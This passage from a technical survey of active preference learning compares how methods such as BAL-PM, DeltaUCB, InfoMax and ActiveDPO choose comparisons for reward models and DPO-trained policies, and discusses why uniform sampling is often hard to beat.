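Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the batch methods did better because they chose from a ready-made list of queries, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of movements and got stuck on poor ones. The same thing happened in later tests by Biyik and colleagues, who say that one-at-a-time selection from the same list would beat even their best batch method but would be far too slow.

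In those later, much larger tests, Biyik and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, added the DPP, and simulated 100 reward functions on each of five tasks. Each method chose six batches of ten queries, or nine batches on the spacecraft task. The DPP was significantly better than every other batch method on four tasks, and successive elimination was best on the spacecraft task. Greedy top-k came last overall. A direct search for the batch with the most joint information, limited to the running time of the slowest other method, came third.

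*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers rarely select diverse batches because finding the best one is computationally intractable. But approximate methods take little compute, at least on this scale. On each task, the fastest and slowest batch methods differed by less than half a second per query, and other steps took most of the time.

However, the simulated conditions were very favourable to these methods. The raters never made a mistake, and the true reward was a weighted sum of the same three to six features that the methods used to measure distance, so queries that looked similar tested the same thing. Ten people also answered 150 queries on each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving and about 100 to learn tossing, but every query came from successive elimination, so no other method was tested with people.

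### BAL-PM and repeated prompts

Melo and colleagues designed a method called BAL-PM to stop batches from returning to the same prompts. It adds an entropy term to the information gain, which favours prompts from parts of the pool with few labels. The prompts in their main experiment were Reddit posts, and raters had compared two summaries of each post. The method works like this:

1. A frozen language model turns each post into an embedding.
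2. For each post, the system finds the distance to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole pool. A long distance means that the post is in a sparse region.
3. It counts how many posts within that distance have labels already or are in the current batch.
4. It scores each candidate by its information gain plus 0.01 times the entropy term, which rises with the distance from step 2 and falls with the count from step 3.
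5. It adds the highest-scoring candidate to the batch, updates the counts, and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the batch has 320 comparisons.

The entropy term is the logarithm of the distance minus a function of the count that grows roughly like a logarithm. The first labelled neighbour lowers the term by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. A few labels therefore quickly make a region less attractive, but the method can still return to it if the reward models disagree strongly enough there. The information gain stays fixed while the batch fills up, so only the counts need updating.

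The experiment used a pool of about 92,000 comparisons with human labels and ran each method five times. BAL-PM matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 33% fewer labels on new Reddit comparisons and about 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. All the training labels came from Reddit, so the news result tests how well the reward model carries over to another kind of text.

Information gain without the entropy term was no better than uniform sampling on Reddit, much as Gleave and Irving had found. The entropy term alone also did worse than the combination, so uncertainty and diversity both contributed. BAL-PM also outperformed PowerBALD and two other forms of randomised top-k. The saving on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

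The 33% saving in labels comes from a small gain in accuracy. Most of the Reddit results have an average log-loss between about 0.63 and 0.61, while a model that always predicted 50% would get 0.69. Because the learning curve is so flat near its end, even a small improvement in log-loss is equivalent to thousands of extra labels.

Melo and colleagues chose settings such as the weight of 0.01 by checking performance on a separate set of about 33,000 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 labels that the method itself collected. A developer who is trying to save labels won't have such a set, and may save fewer labels with untuned settings. The experiment also didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether the better reward models would have led to better summaries.

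The method also compares only the prompts, so two very different pairs of summaries of the same post are at zero distance from each other. This suits a pool with many comparisons per post, but it would not help with a pool where every prompt is different and the answers all differ in the same way. Like k-centre selection, the method can favour outliers, because nonsense prompts may get high entropy scores if their embeddings are scattered.

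### Newer tests on language models

More recent experiments suggest that diversity alone is not enough. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a core-set method and BatchBALD were among the methods that did worse than D-optimality, even though both tend to pick varied comparisons.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested diversity on policies trained with DPO. They describe each comparison by its gradient, the direction in which its label would push the policy's parameters. Two comparisons are similar if their labels would change the policy in the same way, regardless of how similar their texts are. BADGE, an older active-learning method, also uses gradients to pick examples that would change the model a lot and in different ways.

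OGC-DPO handles several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and chooses which pair to show and which objective to ask about. It scores each query by multiplying the gap between the policy's current preference and the rater's expected preference by how new the gradient's direction is for that objective. If the policy prefers an answer with probability 0.9, the system expects raters to prefer it with probability 0.1, and the direction has a novelty of 1, the score is 0.8. Once this query is in the batch, a near-copy's score drops to about 0.62, so the method next picks a query with a gap of 0.7 in an unrelated direction.

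This one-by-one procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible gain in coverage, measured by the logarithm of a determinant, while greedy top-k has no such guarantee. But Vu and colleagues acknowledge that wide coverage doesn't ensure a good policy.

Experiments compared OGC-DPO with uniform sampling, APO and ActiveDPO, which scores comparisons only by how novel their gradients are. They covered three language models and three data sets, with reward models replacing human raters and six rounds of 300 labels. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and data set. With the largest model, it scored 10.72 on safety data, against 9.37 for uniform sampling, but on a data set with five objectives the scores were nearly equal, at 69.55 and 69.46.

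ActiveDPO scored below uniform sampling in seven of the nine combinations, though often by less than the margin of error. Selecting for novelty without measuring what the policy still gets wrong therefore seems to work poorly. It's harder to tell how much diversity helps OGC-DPO, because it also differs from ActiveDPO in estimating the raters' preferences and in choosing the objective. The margins of error come from three evaluation seeds, so they don't show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again.

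### Why B-Pref found no benefit

The clearest negative result comes from B-Pref. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues ran six methods ten times each: uniform sampling, disagreement, entropy, k-centre selection, and two hybrids that filtered by disagreement or entropy before applying k-centre selection. Disagreement and entropy led to the best policies. The three methods that used k-centre selection for coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to choose queries.

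This seems to contradict the results in favour of diverse batches, but the experiments differed in at least four ways:

| | Biyik and colleagues | Melo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Best 200 of 500,000 pairs | 92,000 pairs from about 14,000 posts | A random draw of clip pairs |
| Batch size | 10 | 320 | 100 or 200 |
| Distance | Features that determine the reward | Embedding of the post | Raw robot states |
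| Yardstick | Reward model | Reward model | Policy |

Diversity can help only if the batch would otherwise be redundant. A shortlist of the best 200 pairs out of 500,000 is bound to contain many near-copies, and the Reddit pool had six or seven comparisons for each post. B-Pref drew its candidates at random, so they were probably fairly varied already.

Batch size alone doesn't explain the conflict. Larger batches have more room for repetition, so B-Pref should have gained more from diversity than the robot tests, which used batches of ten. But the robot tests had only three to six weights to learn, so even ten queries could easily test the same thing several times, while B-Pref's reward model was a neural network with far more to learn.

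The distance measure is a more likely cause. Raw states are a poor guide to what a comparison tests, so k-centre selection may have spread the B-Pref batches across differences unrelated to the reward. This would also explain why the hybrids failed, since they started with uncertain queries, as the successful methods did, but then used this distance to choose among them.

The measure of success could matter just as much. Covering the whole pool can make the reward model more accurate overall, but it uses labels on behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, the mismatch that Hu and colleagues described. Erskine and colleagues describe a newer method, DUO, that selects comparisons for informativeness, diversity and closeness to the current policy.

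We can't tell from these experiments which of the four conditions mattered most, because all four changed at once. Before adding a diversity step, a developer can check for redundancy by comparing the number of distinct prompts in a top-k batch with the number in a uniformly drawn batch of the same size. Where prompts rarely repeat, the developer can instead compare the average distance from each query to its nearest neighbour in the batch. If the two batches have similar values, there is little repetition to remove.

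## Choosing which two responses to compare when the aim is a better policy

A chatbot can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a developer whose budget allows one comparison per prompt has to choose which two answers to show raters. Methods based on uncertainty scores or statistical designs choose the pair expected to improve the reward model most. DPO, however, trains the policy directly on the pair, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A pair that is very informative for a reward model may therefore be a poor training example for the policy.

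Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and four models answer. The current reward model gives each answer an estimated reward and a margin of error:

| Answer | Estimate | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and correct | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B: correct but wordy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| C: a poem about scattered light | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D: "it reflects the sea" | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 to −0.6 |

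The four answers make six pairs, and the methods below disagree about which one to send.

### Dueling bandits

A bandit problem is named after slot machines. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. In a dueling bandit, the gambler tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better, just as a rater's choice shows only which of two answers is better. Melikidze and colleagues tested three methods from this field.

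**InfoMax** picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. For each pair, it calculates one answer's highest and lowest chance of winning. The highest puts that answer at the top of its range and the other at the bottom of its own, and the lowest does the reverse. The pair's score is the difference between the two chances. C could beat D by 2.9 points or lose by 0.9, which gives it a 95% chance of winning at most and 29% at least, for a score of 0.66. InfoMax picks C and D because no other pair scores above 0.50.

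**Double Thompson sampling** draws a random reward for each answer from within its range and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again to find the second answer, repeating until the two differ. C can't score above 1.5 and A can't score below 1.7, so only A and B ever win a draw. A wins about 74% of the time and B wins the rest, so the method ends up comparing A with B. (After a set number of failed attempts, it picks the second answer at random.)

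**MaxMinLCB** computes each answer's worst-case chance of beating its toughest opponent. That chance is 38% for A, 29% for B and about 2% for C and D. The method picks A, which has the highest chance, and pairs it with B, A's toughest opponent.

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have mathematical guarantees of low regret, which is the total quality lost by trying worse options. Low regret matters if the raters are also the chatbot's users, because any bad response they're asked to compare is also a bad answer to their question.

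### Learning from a difference in quality

Showing raters bad answers may also be useful. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning to prefer one answer to a worse one, even if it could already write something better than both.

The first test of this used an artificial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed it, to 6.1. The model learned from the comparisons whether to write more or fewer headings, but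 they contained no information about how many to write.

In a more realistic experiment, Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had preference training and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 of judging by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The rule that the larger model's answer is better agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, so training worked despite a fair number of doubtful labels.

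Geng and colleagues also prove a simplified version for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. The quality of each model is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If the student has quality a₀ and the teachers have qualities a₁ and a₂, the student can improve when

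(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. With many weights, it is usually close to zero. Teachers of quality 0.3 and 0.1 can then improve a student of quality 0.6, because 0.2 × 0.64 is positive. The useful signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect.

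To find out how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu model on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse, and both matched the 72-billion-parameter model with another large one, of 32 or 14 billion parameters. In those runs, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good behaviour.

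### Selecting for a large gap

Pairing a large model's answer with a small model's produces a quality gap on average, but not for every prompt. Melikidze and colleagues designed two active methods that look for a gap among the answers to each prompt.

**Double reverse Thompson sampling** uses one random draw to find the best answer and a separate draw to find the worst. In the example, the best is always A or B, and the worst is D five times out of six and C otherwise. The most common pair, A and D, comes up about 62% of the time.

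**DeltaUCB** (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's. A could beat D by up to 3.7 points and C by up to 3.8, so DeltaUCB picks A and C. The estimated gap between A and D is larger, but C's range extends lower than D's.

| Method | Pair it sends | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | C and D | 1.0 |
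| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.2 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.2 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | Usually A and D | 3.0 |
| DeltaUCB | A and C | 2.0 |

### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

Earlier studies had mostly tested selection methods on either reward models or policies. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024), who adapted double Thompson sampling to reward-model training, tested on reward models, while Kveton and colleagues (2025), who worked on active learning for DPO, tested on policies. ActiveUltraFeedback tested every method on both.

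The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, in batches of 64. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt. To vary the answers further, the researchers told each model to focus on a randomly chosen quality: being helpful, truthful or honest. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model supplied the estimates and margins of error.

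A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters acted as the rater. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. Whole-number scores tied in about 15% of pairs in a trial, so the researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

They then used each method's data to train the Tulu 3 8B model both as a policy, with DPO, and as a reward model. The policy gain below is the average improvement on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and how well people would like the answers. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2. The first three columns give the judge's average scores for the selected answers.

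| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
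| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

All three bandit methods produced worse policies than random pairs, and the two new methods produced much better ones. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference. The new methods still do better without it, with average gains of 0.083 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.067 for DeltaUCB, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

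The reward-model results are closer. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, and InfoMax beat random selection by only 0.019. On three other sets of prompts, it was ahead by 0.021 and 0.031 on two and behind by 0.054 on the third, so the results don't suggest a reliable advantage.

MaxMin compares the best of the 30 answers with the worst. Melikidze and colleagues group it with the passive methods because it ignores the reward model's estimates, but the judge has to score all 30 answers before MaxMin can pick two, which takes 15 times as many judgements per prompt as random selection. Human raters who only compared pairs would need at least 43 comparisons to find the best and worst of 30 answers, even if they never made a mistake. The UltraFeedback rule needs only four judgements per prompt. The judge scores four random answers, and the rule pairs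 the best with one of the other three.

The main results for the new methods look somewhat lucky. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five different random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both still more than double the gain from random pairs. But the average reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. They had tuned the uncertainty model separately for each active method and for each of the two uses. Choosing the best of several settings tends to favour lucky runs, which may explain part of the drop.

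The policy results held up on the other sets of prompts, the largest of which had 272,000. On all three, both new methods gained two to three times as much as random selection. DeltaUCB's reward models also beat those trained with random selection, by 0.023 to 0.039.

Changing the training algorithm made a bigger difference. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train the policy directly on comparisons:

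| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double reverse Thompson | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

With SimPO, random selection nearly caught up, and the remaining differences were no larger than the typical variation between seeds. So with all 60,000 labels, much of the benefit of seeking a large gap was specific to DPO. The new methods still reached their best results with far fewer labels under all three algorithms. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the policy's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 76% to almost zero.

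### Why good answers can make bad pairs

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as their designers intended, and even the rejected ones scored about 4.6 on average. But a policy learns little from a comparison between two excellent answers. In the example, if the rater slightly prefers A to B, DPO pushes the policy away from B, a correct explanation of why the sky is blue. Preferring A to D would instead push it away from a common mistake.

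InfoMax failed for a different reason. Large recent models scored consistently high, so the reward model's uncertainty about their answers was low. Small, older models sometimes answered well but often didn't, which made their answers more uncertain, so InfoMax kept choosing them. The preferred answers in its pairs averaged only 3.67, barely above the rejected answers in random pairs, so the policy was learning to tell mediocre answers from slightly worse ones.

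When Melikidze and colleagues let double reverse Thompson sampling choose only among responses from the 15 largest models, the policy got much worse, because few of the responses were bad. Using only the 15 smallest models worked reasonably well, and a pool of just ten, the five largest and the five smallest, was competitive with all 30.

Selecting for uncertainty can still work well in other kinds of systems. It contributed to the tenfold reduction in labels achieved by Asghari and colleagues, whose work on efficient exploration follows that of Dwaracherla and colleagues. Their comparisons trained a reward model rather than the policy itself, so a pair of mediocre responses could still help the policy indirectly by correcting the reward model. All the candidates also came from the current policy, so the batches couldn't fill up with erratic answers from much weaker models.

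### How many labels the gap saves

Melikidze and colleagues say that their methods match or beat earlier ones with as little as one sixth of the labels. This is true of policies trained with DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new method produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected labels to match the full data set without active selection, a saving of only one third. A developer who needs both a policy and a reward model should plan around the smaller saving.

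Using fewer labels doesn't necessarily reduce computation. For 10,000 labels, the new method has to generate 300,000 answers with the full pool of models. With the ten-model pool it would need 100,000, though half of them would come from very large models. Random selection can pick two models in advance for each prompt, so it needs only 120,000 answers for 60,000 labels.

### Active selection with the policy's own answers

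Many developers don't have 30 other models to draw on, so they compare answers from the policy itself. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used DPO's implicit reward to choose among these comparisons. This reward rises as an answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random, and have the current policy write two answers to each.
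2. Calculate the gap between the two implicit rewards.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to the rater.
4. Train the original model again on all the labels collected so far.

In the first round, the policy and the original model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the gaps between rewards can't guide the selection. In later rounds, a large gap means that the implicit rewards strongly favor one response. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find pairs where raters preferred the other response, since DPO makes its largest corrections there.

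They tested the method on two tasks, running each method nine times and using GPT-4 as both rater and evaluator. On film reviews, 256 selected labels gave a win rate of 82% against the original model, compared with 76% for random labels. By 768 labels, the lead had shrunk to two percentage points. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate against human-written summaries was 60% with 512 selected labels and 56% with random ones. Choosing prompts by how varied the policy's answers were did little better than random selection.

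The selected pairs included many confident mistakes, but these may not fully explain the gains. Suppose the policy predicts with 95% probability that A beats D. The label produces a correction proportional to 0.05 if the rater agrees and 0.95 if the rater disagrees. If such predictions are right 95% of the time, the average is 0.095. For a pair with a 50% prediction, the value is 0.5 whichever answer the rater prefers. By this measure, confident predictions produce larger corrections on average only if they are wrong more than half the time. The selected answers may also have differed more in quality, in which case delta learning would explain some of the benefit.

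The policies in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters. Oh and colleagues later tested online DPO with newer models and found no consistent gain over random selection.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, object that rules like Muldrew and colleagues' have no theoretical guarantee. They go back to uncertainty, but measure it in the policy itself. They calculate the gradient of each answer's implicit reward, then score a pair by

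√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where g is the difference between the two answers' gradients and V adds up the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen. This is the standard error from statistical design with gradients in place of fixed features. Updating V after every choice, even within a batch, makes near-copies less attractive.

A full gradient has one number per model parameter, so ActiveDPO computes it only for a small set of added parameters and uses a random projection to compress it to, for example, 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to the same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short ones. The theory covers wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusions extend to transformers, the networks behind language models.

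Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO beat earlier methods on several models and data sets, but in experiments by Vu and colleagues it usually performed slightly below uniform sampling. Its selection score doesn't require either answer to be good or the gap between them to be large, so ActiveDPO could have the same weakness as InfoMax.

Mehta and colleagues also gave up their method's theoretical guarantee when they adapted it to DPO. The original method estimates how often an answer would beat a randomly chosen one. The practical version, AE-DPO, instead selects whole batches by the confidence interval of the reward.

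### How large a gap should a query have?

The methods in this report give three different answers:

| Gap | Argument for it | What it should improve most |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | The rater's choice is hardest to predict | The reward model's ranking of close pairs |
| Moderate | The outputs differ clearly, but the outcome isn't a foregone conclusion | The precision of the reward model's weights |
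| Large | The label is probably right and gives a clear direction | A policy trained with DPO |

DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in the main experiment from pairs with a large average gap, 2.59 on the judge's scale. The results therefore don't support a simple rule of using small or moderate gaps for reward models and large gaps for policies. Even if the five-seed average of 0.282 is more accurate than that result, the large gaps did no visible harm. The two methods with the smallest gaps, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, produced reward models clearly worse than random selection did.

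One explanation is that DeltaUCB also favors responses of uncertain quality. In the example, it chose C over D because C's quality was less certain, so comparing C with A could provide information about an unfamiliar kind of answer. A pair whose outcome the model can already predict would provide much less. The judge is also more likely to label clear differences correctly.

The judge's scores and the Bradley-Terry model also use different scales, so a gap of 2.59 in the judge's scores doesn't mean that the better answer wins 93% of the time, as it would in the Bradley-Terry model. A gap that is large on the judge's scale may be moderate on the scale of a reward model that hasn't yet learned to recognise the difference. For the same reason, Geng and colleagues' threshold of 0.55 isn't a universal target. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 0.96, yet pairs with larger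 gaps still produced much better policies.

A large gap between the two responses is not enough on its own to train a good reward model. DeltaQwen led to the best policy but by far the worst reward model. It always compares responses from the same two models, so a reward model can do well on its data by learning to recognise which model wrote an answer. DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling choose from 30 models, which makes that shortcut less useful.

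No experiment here isolates how the size of the gap affects reward models, because the selection methods also changed the quality, variety and uncertainty of the answers. Geng and colleagues' 21 pairings come closest to isolating this effect for policies. Training reward models on the same 21 data sets would be a useful next test, though each data set compares only two models, so a reward model could learn the same shortcut as with DeltaQwen.

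## Why uniform sampling is hard to beat

Many methods that should comfortably beat uniform sampling have only matched it or done worse. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, tested three bandit methods, and random pairs trained better policies than all of them. Similar surprises date back almost to the start of preference learning with neural networks. Uniform sampling does sometimes lose, as on B-Pref's four-legged robot, where choosing pairs by uncertainty led to better policies.

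### Head-to-head tests

Christiano and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement by rerunning their system with random queries and changing nothing else. They averaged five runs on each robot task, with 700 scripted labels per run, and three runs on each Atari game, with 5,500 labels per run. Disagreement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Gleave and Irving later wrote that it made better use of the labels on around three quarters of the tasks. That's a decent record, but with only three to five runs per task, the closer results could be due to luck.

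A year later, a team that included three of the same researchers stopped selecting clips by ensemble uncertainty. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each and picked every clip at random. They would have preferred to select by uncertainty, but using the ensemble's estimates had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed down the reward model's updates.

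In the more recent *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to satisfy several scripted raters with conflicting priorities. On a running task, they compared uniform sampling with a method that took the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times as large as the batch. Over five runs, entropy selection stayed slightly ahead, but uniform sampling recovered most of the achievable return. Clip length mattered more than the selection method. With 300 queries per rater, the policy trained on single-step comparisons improved faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while the policy trained on 50-step clips overtook it and kept improving.

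The largest of these tests on language models is the one by Oh and colleagues. They used online DPO, in which the current policy writes fresh answers for every round of labelling. Their four policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The active method worked in two steps:

1. Rank the prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers, and keep the highest.
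2. From those prompts, send the judge the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

Across 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, with three runs of each method, uniform sampling had the higher average win rate in 17. In the other ten, either active selection led by three percentage points or less, or collapsed runs had dragged down the average for uniform sampling. When a model from the GPT-5 family was the judge, uniform sampling won every time:

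| Task | Policy | Judge | Uniform | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

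These are win rates against the model that training started from, so a policy at 49% has not improved. Active selection had one advantage on the harmlessness task. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the actively trained policies scored 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher on general benchmarks than the uniformly trained ones.

On one H200 graphics processor, each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with uniform sampling. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. Whether that matters depends on the cost of a label, since 14 cents is a lot to add to the cost of an automatic judgement but very little to add to the cost of a doctor's.

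The experiment tests only one selection method, which estimates entropy from the log-probability of whole answers without dividing by their length. A 300-word answer will usually score higher than a 100-word answer that is just as predictable word for word, so the method probably favours prompts that call for long answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for diversity, or for both diversity and uncertainty, might work better.

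Several explanations fit these results, and more than one can apply to the same experiment. Researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### The training labels match the test

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training queries. Uniform sampling gives the training labels roughly the same mix of queries as the test set. If 10% of the pool is about cooking, about 10% of the labels will be too. The average loss on a random set of queries is also an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole pool. An active method trains the model on a different mix from the one it is tested on.

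The mismatch does the most harm when the reward model is too simple to fit all of the raters' preferences. Suppose it scores answers only by their length. In 90% of the pool, raters prefer the shorter answer. The other 10% are requests for detailed instructions, where they prefer the longer one. With uniformly drawn labels, the model learns that shorter is better and gets 90% of the pool right. If an active method took 60% of its labels from the requests for instructions, the model would learn that longer is better and get only 10% of the pool right.

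A standard correction for this is to divide each label's weight by the probability that the method selects that query. But a few unlikely queries can then get large weights, which make the fit less stable. Greedy top-k also gives most of the pool no chance of selection, so no weighting can make up for the missing queries.

The bias is a mathematical fact, but it is still conjecture that it explains the experiments, because none of the head-to-head tests measured how much of the result it accounts for. It should matter less for a large neural network, which can learn one rule for instructions and another for everything else. It also can't always decide the outcome, because Zhao and Jun's active rule beat uniform sampling on Anthropic's data even though they split the data at random into training and test sets, which should favour uniform sampling.

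### Random batches are already spread out

A random draw covers everything common in the pool without measuring any distances. The chance that n uniform labels all miss a type of query that makes up a share s of the pool is (1 − s)ⁿ. For 300 labels, this gives:

| Share of the pool | Chance that all 300 labels miss it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

Random batches also contain few repeats. If every post in Melo and colleagues' Reddit pool had the same number of comparisons, 320 uniform draws would cover about 316 different posts, compared with about 220 for their information-gain batches. To beat uniform sampling, an active method therefore has to gain more from choosing informative comparisons than it loses through repetition.

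A result from Melo and colleagues partly tests this explanation. On the same pool, information gain beat uniform sampling only after they added a term that spread the batch across different prompts. This suggests that a lack of spread was holding the active method back, at least in a pool with many comparisons per post. It also shows that uniform sampling can lose to a method that combines spread with uncertainty.

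### Uncertainty estimates can be too weak to help

An active method chooses comparisons using a model trained only on the labels collected so far. Careful selection could help most when there are few labels, but that is also when the model is worst at predicting where it is wrong.

Gleave and Irving considered three possible reasons why their ensemble had failed to beat random selection on summaries: its uncertainty estimates were poor, the rule that used them to choose comparisons was poor, or all the comparisons were about equally informative, so no method could do much better than random. They tested the estimates and found that disagreement within the ensemble explained at most 13% of the variation in the model's errors. They thought the selection rule was unlikely to be the problem because a similar rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues. To check whether the comparisons differed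 enough in value, they suggested repeatedly adding whichever labelled comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data, which would estimate how much even an ideal method could gain.

A rough calculation shows how much a weak estimate costs. Their method picked the best of 16 random candidates each time. If scores and errors both follow bell curves, a perfect score would select queries with errors about 1.77 standard deviations above average. An imperfect score achieves that figure times its correlation with the errors:

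- perfect estimates: 1.77
- 42 ensemble members, with a correlation of 0.36: 0.64
- three members, with a correlation of 0.25: 0.44.

By this calculation, poor estimates should shrink the benefit of active selection to between a quarter and just over a third, not eliminate it. Probably either something else also reduced the benefit, or what remained was too small to detect in five runs.

This explanation is the best tested, but the measurements come from one task and from ensembles that all started from the same pretrained model. Other ways of estimating uncertainty may do better. Zhao and Jun, for example, succeeded with a linear layer on a frozen language model, for which statistical theory supplies confidence intervals. In their experiment, smallest-margin selection started slowly, which also fits the idea that early estimates are poor.

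### Uncertain queries draw noisier answers

The comparisons that a reward model can't predict include many that raters can't agree on. To find out which of two outputs raters prefer, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share of raters who prefer the better one. It works out at 3 if they split 75 to 25 and 99 if they split 55 to 45, so the closer pair takes 33 times as many answers. An active method that fills its batches with close pairs may therefore learn little about any of them. (This overstates the cost somewhat, because a reward model can combine answers to similar queries.)

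Ordinary classification tasks provide indirect evidence. In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) measured how many times more labels random selection needs than uncertainty sampling to reach the same error. This ratio was higher for tasks where less error remained after training on all the data, and it was at least three where that error was below 10%.

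Preference data are nowhere near that range. When Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all of their roughly 93,000 comparisons, using the same model size as in their selection test, it agreed with raters on only 62% of new comparisons. At an error of 38%, the pattern Mussmann and Liang found suggests a small saving at best. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so there were also only 12 percentage points for any selection method to gain.

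Gleave and Irving conjecture that choosing comparisons with predictions near 50% failed because of noise. That doesn't explain why choosing by ensemble variance also failed, since disagreement between models is supposed to separate ignorance from noise. B-Pref's results with a simulated rater who could declare ties also suggest that noise isn't always harmful.

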